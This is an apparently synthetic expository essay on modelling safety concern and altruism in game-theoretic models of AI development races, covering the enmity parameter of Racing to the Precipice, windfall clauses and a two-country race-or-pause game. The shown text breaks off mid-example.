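# Modelling Non-Selfish Values such as Safety Concern in Game-Theoretic Models of AI Development

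## What payoffs can contain, and how they can mislead

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists and political scientists have long used it to study markets, auctions and arms races. More recently, researchers have used it to model the development of advanced AI as a race, in which companies or countries compete to build powerful systems and can move faster by giving up safety. A developer may want to avoid a catastrophe for reasons well beyond its own profit, and anyone who models the race has to decide whether and how to represent that wish.

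A game consists of players, each player's available choices, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how much the player prefers that outcome, whatever the reason for the preference. To predict what the players will do, modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

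The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and the players end up with 1 each instead of 3. In a race, cooperating would mean taking the time needed for safety, and defecting would mean rushing ahead.

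Those four numbers need not represent money, and the mathematics of game theory does not require players to be selfish. Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, urged economists to abandon the idea that rationality implies self-regarding behaviour.

### Expected utility and its free scale

The results of a race are uncertain, so payoffs have to rank gambles as well as sure things. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this is possible. Their theorem has four conditions:

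- The player can compare any two prospects.
- Its preferences do not run in a circle.
- If it ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middling one (continuity).
- Its preference between two prospects survives when someone mixes both, at the same odds, with the same third prospect (independence).

Any player who meets these conditions behaves as if it assigned a number to each outcome and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average, called expected utility. The conditions don't restrict what the player cares about. Self-interest, meaning concern only for what happens to oneself (such as one's own profit, power or survival), is one of many possible bases for the numbers.

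Suppose a developer prefers its own safe success to a rival's, prefers either to a catastrophe, and is indifferent between the rival's guaranteed success and a gamble with a 90% chance of its own success and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If its own success has a payoff of 1 and catastrophe has a payoff of 0, the rival's success must have a payoff of 0.9. One developer might arrive at 0.9 because a rival's success would still leave it a decent share of the market, and another because it mostly wants somebody to get the technology right. Their predicted choices among these outcomes would be the same.

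The scale of the payoffs is arbitrary. Multiplying every payoff by 100 and subtracting 50 gives 50, 40 and −50, and changes no choice. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs are meaningful. Here, the gap between the two successes is a tenth of the gap between the developer's own success and the catastrophe, on either scale. A payoff of −50 for catastrophe therefore can't be interpreted without the other payoffs. The theorem also does not justify comparing one player's 40 with another's.

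### The weighted objective

The usual way to write concern into a payoff is to add terms to the player's own gain:

payoff = own gain + *a* × (others' welfare) − *c* × (harm of a catastrophe)

*a* and *c* are concern weights. When both are zero, the player is purely self-interested. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) model altruism in this way in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, where a player's objective is (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the cost to everyone. When the cost to everyone is the sum of individual costs, this equals the player's own cost plus α times everybody else's, so α plays the same role as *a*. They present the formula as a simplification for studying what kind of effect altruism has, and caution against expecting it to describe real behaviour accurately.

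The terms in the sum need a common unit, and the free scale can mislead a modeller. Suppose rushing brings a developer a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, while care brings a gain of 6 and a 1% chance. If the modeller sets the harm at 1,000 and leaves other people's welfare aside, rushing adds 4 to the gain and 40 to the expected harm, so the developer rushes only if *c* is below 0.1. If the modeller sets the harm at 10,000, the cut-off is 0.01. We therefore can't infer much about a developer from a "low" concern weight without knowing how large a harm it multiplies. The modeller may also count some harm twice, because a catastrophe is itself a loss of welfare to others. If the *a* term already includes that loss, the *c* term should cover only what remains.

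A developer may fear a catastrophe for different reasons, which belong in different parts of its payoff. It may fear losing its investment, its staff's lives or its reputation. These losses belong under own gain, and they do not grow with the number of victims. A developer that feared only for its own survival, for example, would see no difference between a disaster that destroyed it alone and one that destroyed everybody. The developer may also care about harm to other people, whoever causes it, or dread being the one who caused it. Safety concern is the wish to avoid a catastrophe for reasons other than the developer's own losses, so it includes both of these motives.

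Different motives for avoiding a catastrophe can lead developers to opposite choices. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer stays out of the race. If the developer joins, the total chance falls to 15%, with 10 percentage points coming from its own system and 5 from the rival's. Other things equal, a developer that fears for itself or cares about others would join, because joining lowers the total risk. A developer that minds only being the cause would stay out, because joining raises its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 0 to 10%. A payoff function with a single catastrophe term, the same whoever is responsible, cannot represent this second developer.

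Payoffs can also represent reciprocity, as well as unconditional goodwill. In *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, Hwang and Bowles (2012) model contributions to a common project. The weight each person places on another's payoff depends on how much the other has contributed, and it can turn negative towards free riders.

### An altruist in the prisoner's dilemma

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studied the prisoner's dilemma with players who add a weight *a* times the other's gain to their own. With the gains above, a player's payoffs become:

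| Own choice | Other's choice | Own gain | Other's gain | Payoff with weight *a* | Payoff at *a* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3*a* | 4.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5*a* | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *a* | 1.5 |

Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good for the altruist as defecting when 5*a* ≥ 1 + *a*, or *a* ≥ 1/4. Against a cooperator, the condition is 3 + 3*a* ≥ 5, or *a* ≥ 2/3. The threshold is lower against a defector, perhaps surprisingly, because cooperating then lowers the altruist's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the altruist's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by only 3.

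If both players put a weight below 1/4 on the other's payoff, both defect, as they would without altruism. If both weights are above 2/3, both cooperate whatever the other does. Between these values, each player's best choice is the opposite of the other's, so moderate altruism turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. For example, if both weights are 1/2, there are two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which each cooperates with probability 2/3.

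Other material gains reverse the order of the cut-offs. Suppose mutual cooperation brings each player 3, mutual defection brings each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player now loses 2 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by cooperating with a cooperator, and the cut-offs become 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Concern weights between these cut-offs produce a coordination game, in which restraint is best if the other player is restrained and racing is best if the other races. (In Hashidate's proposition for this type of game, fully selfish players cooperate, but the payoff table in the same draft contradicts this. The cut-offs here follow the table.) The same concern weight of 1/2 can therefore produce two different kinds of game, depending on the material gains.

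### When altruism makes equilibria worse

More altruism can also do real damage, as economists have known since the 1980s. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists are open to exploitation and reluctant to punish betrayal, which makes agreements hard to enforce and can leave every member of a family worse off. In their paper, an altruist may also take undesirable actions simply to discourage later exploitation.

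The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the enforcement problem. Selfish players who play it repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect permanently after a betrayal. Once *a* exceeds 1/4, that threat is no longer credible, because the victim would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return. Other threats remain credible in this particular game. For example, the betrayer could have to make amends by cooperating while the victim defects. Players can therefore still enforce the agreement, although altruism removes the simplest way of doing so.

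Hwang and Bowles found a related effect without repeated play. In their model, people contribute to a common project partly because others will punish them if they don't, and altruism makes people punish less. If each unit of effort returns 0.2 to every member and the reciprocity motive has strength 0.4, their formulas give contributions of 0.5 of full effort with no altruism and 0.25 when altruism reaches 0.2. Contributions start to rise again only when altruism exceeds about 0.24. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment with American students that gives some support for this drop in punishment, though the effect was small. One standard deviation more altruism went with 0.13 standard deviations less spending on punishment.

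The most precise results concern congestion games, in which players choose roads, machines or other facilities that slow down as more people use them. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. For a finite number of players and delays that increase linearly with use, the bound on this ratio that Chen and colleagues discuss is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), where α is the players' level of altruism. The bound rises from 2.5 when players are selfish (α = 0) to 3 when they are fully altruistic (α = 1).

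*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the mechanism with a small cost-sharing game, in which players split the fixed price of whatever facility they use. There are two players, and one facility costs 1 while the other costs 4. If both use the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch and pay 1. An altruist with α = 1/2 gives equal weight to its own payment and the total cost. Switching alone would leave its partner paying the full 4 and raise the total from 4 to 5, so the altruist scores both staying and switching at 3 and has no reason to move. Both players therefore stay, at four times the necessary cost. If the second facility had any price between 2 and 4, selfish players would switch to the cheaper one but these altruists would not.

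According to Chen and colleagues, more situations are stable when players are altruistic, because any change one player makes alone may hurt someone else. These situations include better outcomes as well as worse ones. In linear congestion games, the paper's upper bound on the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost falls from 2 to 1 as altruism becomes complete. When there are so many players that no single one affects the delay, uniform altruism also improves the worst-case ratio, from 4/3 to 1.

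Altruists can make outcomes worse when only part of a population is altruistic. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) studied road networks in which some traffic is fully altruistic and the rest is selfish. The harm is greatest when the two groups are equal in size. With linear delays, total delay can then be 1.5 times what it would be if all traffic were selfish, whereas all-altruistic traffic is always optimal. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) identified conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to help. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) found that, in the class of games they studied, altruists can do harm only if the social welfare function is convex and the altruistic group is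 large enough.

The bounds describe the worst game in a class, and Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of the effect, so these results do not forecast what AI developers will do. But the examples show that the outcome is not always better when players care more, so a modeller has to solve the game to find out whether more concern helps.

### The objection that anything goes

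If payoffs can contain any preference, a sceptic can fairly ask what the theory rules out. A modeller could infer that a company's concern weight was low if it released a risky system and high if it held the system back. Such an account predicts nothing, because it would fit anything the company did.

The modeller must fix the payoffs before making the prediction, using evidence other than the behaviour being predicted. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured experimental subjects' altruism by how much they gave away in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum with another, and then checked whether it accounted for play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Giving was correlated with cooperation when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium, but not when it had one. So the measured preference failed part of the test, which could not have happened if it had been inferred from the play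 itself.

Fixing the *form* of the payoff also rules out some behaviour, even when nobody knows the weight. In the prisoner's dilemma with gains of 5, 3, 1 and 0, anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator (*a* of at least 2/3) must also cooperate with a defector (*a* of at least 1/4). So no value of *a* produces the familiar pattern of cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. If players behave that way, the simple altruist's payoff is wrong for them. The modeller can add a reciprocity term, but the repaired model then needs new evidence.

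### Three tests of distortion

A model distorts a developer's safety concern when it fails any of these tests:

1. Ranking: the payoff puts outcomes, and gambles over them, in the order in which the developer puts them.
2. Independence: the modeller set the payoff without using the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain.
3. Completeness: the model includes whatever else the concern depends on, such as beliefs, rules and rivals.

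A payoff with one fixed penalty for catastrophe, whoever causes it, fails on ranking if the developer mainly fears being the cause, because it treats a catastrophe caused by a rival as equally bad. A concern weight inferred from a decision to delay a product fails on independence if the modeller then uses it to explain that delay. Spending or choices in another setting would be better evidence of the developer's concern. The developer's own statements are weaker evidence because it is easy to claim to be worried, but they at least predate the decision.

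Completeness is the hardest to satisfy, because a payoff can be accurate and the prediction still wrong. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a player with weight 1/2 cooperates if it thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is below 2/3, and defects if it thinks the chance is higher. Two players with the same values can therefore act differently because their beliefs differ. Hashidate found that full cooperation and no cooperation can both be equilibria under the same payoffs and the same correct information about how altruistic people tend to be. This can happen when players do not know each other's altruism and the risk of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit.

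Rules can also be hard to represent as payoffs. A developer that refuses any chance of catastrophe, however small the chance or large the gain, violates the continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so no finite weight on catastrophe can represent its preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally that people committed to a rule can choose something other than what they prefer.

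A modeller who has described one developer's values correctly still needs to know its rival's values to predict what it will do. Suppose the earlier player with weight 1/2 knows its rival's weight. If the rival has weight 0, the rival defects and the player cooperates. If the rival has weight 0.8, the rival cooperates whatever the player does, and the player's best choice is to defect. The player therefore races only against the more careful rival, although its own concern for others is the same in both cases.

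## Racing to the Precipice: concern expressed as low enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. The model, which other researchers have since extended, has no separate payoff term for the fear of a catastrophe. It combines a team's feelings about disasters and about its rivals into a single number, called enmity, so it represents a team that worries a great deal about safety as having low enmity.

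### The race and its payoffs

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, whatever the other teams chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

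The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, skill can change a team's score by up to 10, while dropping all precautions adds only 1, so dropping them rarely decides the race. If µ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions beats a fully careful one regardless of their skill.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every team. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

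Enmity, *e*, is also the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win rather than let a rival succeed safely. This is because winning with safety level *s* is worth *s* on average, while a rival's guaranteed success is worth 1 − *e*. The developer in the earlier example, who was indifferent between a rival's guaranteed success and a 90% chance of its own, has an enmity of 0.1.

### Three equilibria

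The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

In the symmetric equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε:

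- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to move when the benefit equals the cost:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and the highest enmity, *s* is 1/2 and the probability of disaster is also 1/2.

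In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Suppose there are two teams, and a team with capability *x* chooses safety *kx*. Cutting safety by ε takes the team past a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *k*) higher, because the rival gives up part of its advantage for safety. The gain is *ekx* × ε/((1 − *k*)µ). The loss is ε times the team's chance of winning anyway, *x*/µ. The two are equal when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams the formula is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so cutting safety loses them little.

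With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team, the leader, is ahead of the second-best, the follower, by a gap of Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore does better by undercutting whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. If the two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and neither takes any precautions.

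The enmity *e* in that last formula is the follower's. If the two teams had different enmities, even a leader with great safety concern could not raise its safety level above Δ/*e* without being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* mentions differing enmities only as a possible refinement, so its results describe what happens when all teams become more concerned together.

### Where safety concern enters

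A payoff of 0 for disaster does not mean that the teams don't fear one, because the scale of payoffs is arbitrary. Suppose a team's own success is worth *W* to it, a rival's success *R*, and a disaster −*D*. If we add *D* to all three and divide by *W* + *D*, own success becomes 1, disaster becomes 0, and the rival's success becomes (*R* + *D*)/(*W* + *D*). That last number is 1 − *e* in the model, which gives:

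*e* = (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *D*)

Safety concern raises *D*, which lowers enmity, *e*. If *W* is 1 and *R* is 0, enmity is 1 when *D* is 0, 0.5 when *D* is 1, and 0.1 when *D* is 9. The table gives the resulting risks of disaster for two teams and µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Harm of disaster, *D* | Enmity, *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
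| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Without limit | Near 0 | 0% | 33% | Near 0% |

More concern never raises the risk in this model, unlike in some of the altruism models, but how much it helps depends heavily on what the teams know. A team that fears a disaster as much as it wants to win (*D* = 1) is perfectly safe if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but only somewhat safer than an unconcerned team if each knows its own capability.

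Full safety also requires more concern when more teams compete. With no information, it requires *e* to be at most µ/*n*. If *W* is 1, *R* is 0 and µ is 1, *D* has to be at least *n* − 1, which is 1 for two teams, 4 for five and 9 for ten. The concern that makes two teams perfectly safe leaves five teams with a 60% risk. A more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also links a more divided industry to greater danger. Its firms split scarce resources between speed and safety, and dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, extra teams reduce the risk when information is private and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

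The formula loses information about motives. Each of these teams has an enmity of 0.5:

| What the team cares about | *W* | *R* | *D* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its profit; a stake in its rival would give it half as much as winning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Its profit and its own survival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its profit and the harm a disaster would do to others | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its profit and the world, which it thinks a disaster or its rival's success would harm | 1 | −4 | 9 | 0.5 |

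The first two teams are selfish and the other two are not, but all four make the same choices in the race. Hope can also lower enmity, as fear can. If a team cares about AI's benefits to the public, and those benefits would be the same whoever won, the same amount is added to both *W* and *R*. The numerator of the enmity ratio stays the same and the denominator grows. Adding 8 to both for the third team makes *W* 9 and *R* 8, and lowers its enmity from 0.5 to 0.1.

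This loss doesn't matter to a modeller who only wants to predict safety levels, as long as *W*, *R* and *D* describe the team's values completely. They don't if the team, like the developer in an earlier example, minds a disaster only when it is the cause. Suppose such a team values its own success at 1, its own disaster at −1, and a rival's success or disaster at 0. At a safety level of 0.4, winning is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and losing is worth 0, so the team would rather lose. At a safety level of 0.8, winning is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it would rather win, and no single value of *e* represents both preferences.

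### Why nearly friendly teams still take risks

With private information, the table of risks shows a 1 in 3 chance of disaster for two teams with almost no enmity. This is odd, because such teams hardly care who wins and neither wants a disaster. When enmity, *e*, is close to 0, a team's safety level, *x*/(1 + *e*), is almost equal to its capability, *x*. The stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety level is also about 2/3, which leaves a risk of about 1/3.

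Suppose a team with a capability of 0.7 has a rival with 0.4. Their safety levels are just under 0.7 and just under 0.4, so both scores are just above 0 and the stronger team wins narrowly. If it raised its safety to 0.8, it would lose, and the rival would build the AI with a safety level of only 0.4. The team doesn't know its rival's capability, but raising its safety changes the winner only when the rival is weaker, and weaker rivals are less safe. It therefore keeps its own safety down to avoid losing to a less safe team.

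This chain starts with the weakest possible team, one with no capability. It never wins in equilibrium, so it would lose nothing by giving up any precautions, and the slightest enmity is enough to make it do so. Slightly stronger teams then limit their own precautions to stay ahead of it, which leads still stronger teams to do the same.

At exactly *e* = 0, the weakest team no longer has that motive. If every team chooses full safety, each gets the highest possible payoff whoever wins, so this is an equilibrium. The risky equilibrium also remains if ties go to the stronger team, because no team can raise its payoff by changing only its own safety level. Teams with identical aims can therefore fail to reach the outcome they all want.

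When Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2016, they said its practical lessons depended on the results holding in more realistic models. The 1-in-3 result does not hold once luck plays even a small part in who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one with the lower score sometimes wins. The leader's advantage depends on how decisive the race is, which the model represents with a number *m*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5, and over 99% when *m* is 50.

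When luck affects the outcome, even the weakest state sometimes wins, so it has something to lose by being careless. In their formula for private information, safety becomes complete as enmity approaches 0, provided the race is not so decisive that it leaves no room for luck. In a more decisive race, enmity has to be closer to 0 to achieve the same level of safety. The puzzle therefore comes from assuming that the highest score always wins, and does not show a general limit on what safety concern can achieve.

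### When more information increases the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that teams are never safer with information about capabilities than without it. For two teams with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, for example, their formulas give a risk of zero without information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

With private information, there is danger only when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the danger comes from a close second. When µ is large, having one close rival is more likely than having only weak ones, so public information is riskier. Lower enmity can reverse this. At µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information, because at lower enmity a smaller lead is enough to make the follower give up.

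Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether public or private information is more dangerous also depends on how much luck affects the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect dominates only when a small lead is likely to decide the race, which corresponds to a high *m*. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous when it is below.

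*Racing to the Precipice* illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the paper's account of a state that thinks it is behind, but it is weaker evidence about safety because it shows how fast the United States built missiles and little about the precautions it gave up.

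Publishing research affects a race differently from revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that release all their capability findings immediately. This keeps the labs level, which is the most dangerous position in the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's model, however, the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because a lab that speeds up advances its rivals too and gains no lead. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish findings late and keep some private.

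In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2013 paper, a reader objected that a lab does not choose its safety level permanently. It may become far more careful when its leaders come to believe that their current work could cause an existential catastrophe. Information about a team's own progress might then reduce the danger. The objection is fair, because the model does not allow for such a change of mind. Every team knows from the start exactly what risk each level of safety carries, so new information can only change its estimate of its chances of winning.

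### When the losers can cause disasters too

The original model counts only the winner's precautions, but a team may run dangerous tests and still lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's safety count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. A state's precautions then partly benefit its rival, and the state values that benefit only to the extent that it values the rival's success.

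When neither state knows its capability, this multiplies the equilibrium safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), before the ceiling of 1 applies. If both states' precautions count equally, safety falls by half at an enmity of 1, by a quarter at 0.5, and by 5% at 0.1. Besides reducing the temptation to win by cutting corners, low enmity therefore gives each state a reason to take precautions that benefit the other.

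Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they find a disaster. Expected safety rises or stays the same as states, on average, find a disaster worse. They suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, on the grounds that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when facing an autocracy than when facing another democracy. Even if they are wrong about regimes, a modeller who inferred a state's concern from its precautions alone would underestimate that concern whenever the state's rival was careless.

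### Moral values that raise enmity

Concern for the world can also raise enmity. If a team believes that its rival would use powerful AI to oppress people or lock in bad values, it will have moral reasons to give the rival's success a negative value, *R*. For a team with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, enmity is 0.1 when *R* = 0, 0.5 when *R* = −4, and 1 when *R* = −9, where the team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both teams have the same enmity, the public-information risk for µ = 1 rises from 10% to 42% to 67% across these three cases, although their fear of a disaster has not changed.

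Below −9, enmity exceeds 1 and the team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that such hatred is possible but do not analyse it.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is an example of this. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the government pressed on partly because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and they presume it would have taken less risk if the other country had been Britain. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

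But fear of a German bomb can't fully explain the risks the Manhattan Project took. According to Daniel Ellsberg, it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

A comparable fear could affect decisions about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That would mean an enmity *e* of at least 0.1. The paper does not specify whether the officials would be thinking of national power or of what the rival would do to the world. The value of *e* does not distinguish between these motives, but the difference matters to anyone trying to change the officials' minds. Evidence that the rival would govern well might reassure officials worried about the world but not those worried about national power.

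Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can come from the size of the prize as well as from existing hostility. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on safety to be first to build a new fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. A technology that would give one state a large advantage over the others raises enmity between them, even if their feelings about each other stay the same.

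### Lowering enmity by contract

If enmity can depend on the size of the prize, sharing the prize can reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model, under which firms commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because the winner keeps less and the donations go to the same causes whoever wins.

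Let τ be the share that firms pledge and *d* the "donation enmity", which measures how a firm feels about giving the prize away. At *d* = 0 the firm likes donating the prize as much as keeping it, and at *d* = 1 it finds donating as bad as a disaster. The clause changes enmity from *e* to:

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

With *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, pledging half the windfall lowers enmity to about 0.31, and pledging all of it lowers enmity to 0. The clause also multiplies everyone's payoffs by 1 − τ*d*, which doesn't affect safety choices but does affect whether firms want to sign.

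Bova and colleagues found that firms often benefit from pledging their windfall. For two firms with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2, pledging all of it benefits both if *d* is at most about 0.4. When the race is more dangerous, firms would accept less attractive causes. At µ = 1, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.56. This is above the enmity of 0.5, so firms would sign even if they liked the donations slightly less than a rival's success.

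A clause can also work once everyone knows who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough to allow full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the safety it gains is worth more than the profit it gives away. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from signing.

The arrangement could fail in several ways. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if all competitors sign, and they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break its promise. Risk can also remain substantial at low enmity in the private-information case. With two firms, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, pledging 99% of the windfall brings enmity below 0.01, but the original formula still gives a risk of about 34%. The guarantee of safety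 is therefore more convincing if firms know each other's capabilities, or if luck affects who wins.

The windfall clause changes the gap between winning and losing, *W* − *R*, whereas safety concern changes *D*. In a scenario Gan analyses, where racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing labs and labs that follow a common rule. That figure applies when the contest is removed first. If it is removed after each lab has been made to count all the danger it adds, the effect is smaller, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The scenario is illustrative and its labs care only about their own stakes, so the figures don't measure how much moral concern would achieve. They do suggest that a race can become much safer without any change in values, so greater care among firms that had signed a windfall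 clause would not show that they had begun to worry more about catastrophe.

### Risk compensation

Making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. In the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe a model in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer achieves less than expected and can even increase the overall risk.

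Making a technology safer can increase the danger of disaster, because enmity determines how much risk a state will accept. A state with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a risk of disaster of up to 20% to overtake a rival that would otherwise succeed safely. If the technology it needs carries a 30% risk, the state won't use it. If researchers then reduce the risk to 10%, the state will use it, and the danger rises from 0 to 10%.

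Enmity also determines whether it is dangerous for a weaker competitor to catch up. According to the abstract, a highly hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise summarise the model's general result as a larger performance gap raising risk when enmity is high and lowering it when enmity is low. Helping a laggard could therefore reduce the risk between bitter enemies but increase it between competitors who mind less about losing. In the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger gap never makes the winner less safe.

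## Race-or-pause games between two countries

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a team can choose any level of precautions from none to complete. Other models give two countries only two choices, racing or holding back. In these models, greater fear of catastrophe can change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game.

### The RAND game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two identical countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, with the United States and China in mind.

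Each country chooses a *Baseline* strategy or an *Accelerated* one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. That country gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, the value of adopting a technology that someone else developed. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below 1/2. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control over a misaligned system (one with aims its developers did not intend) and conflict between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are:

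| Own choice | Rival chooses Baseline | Rival chooses Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Accelerating against a Baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The higher chance raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also reduces it by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

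Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the game changes when *c* passes 20:

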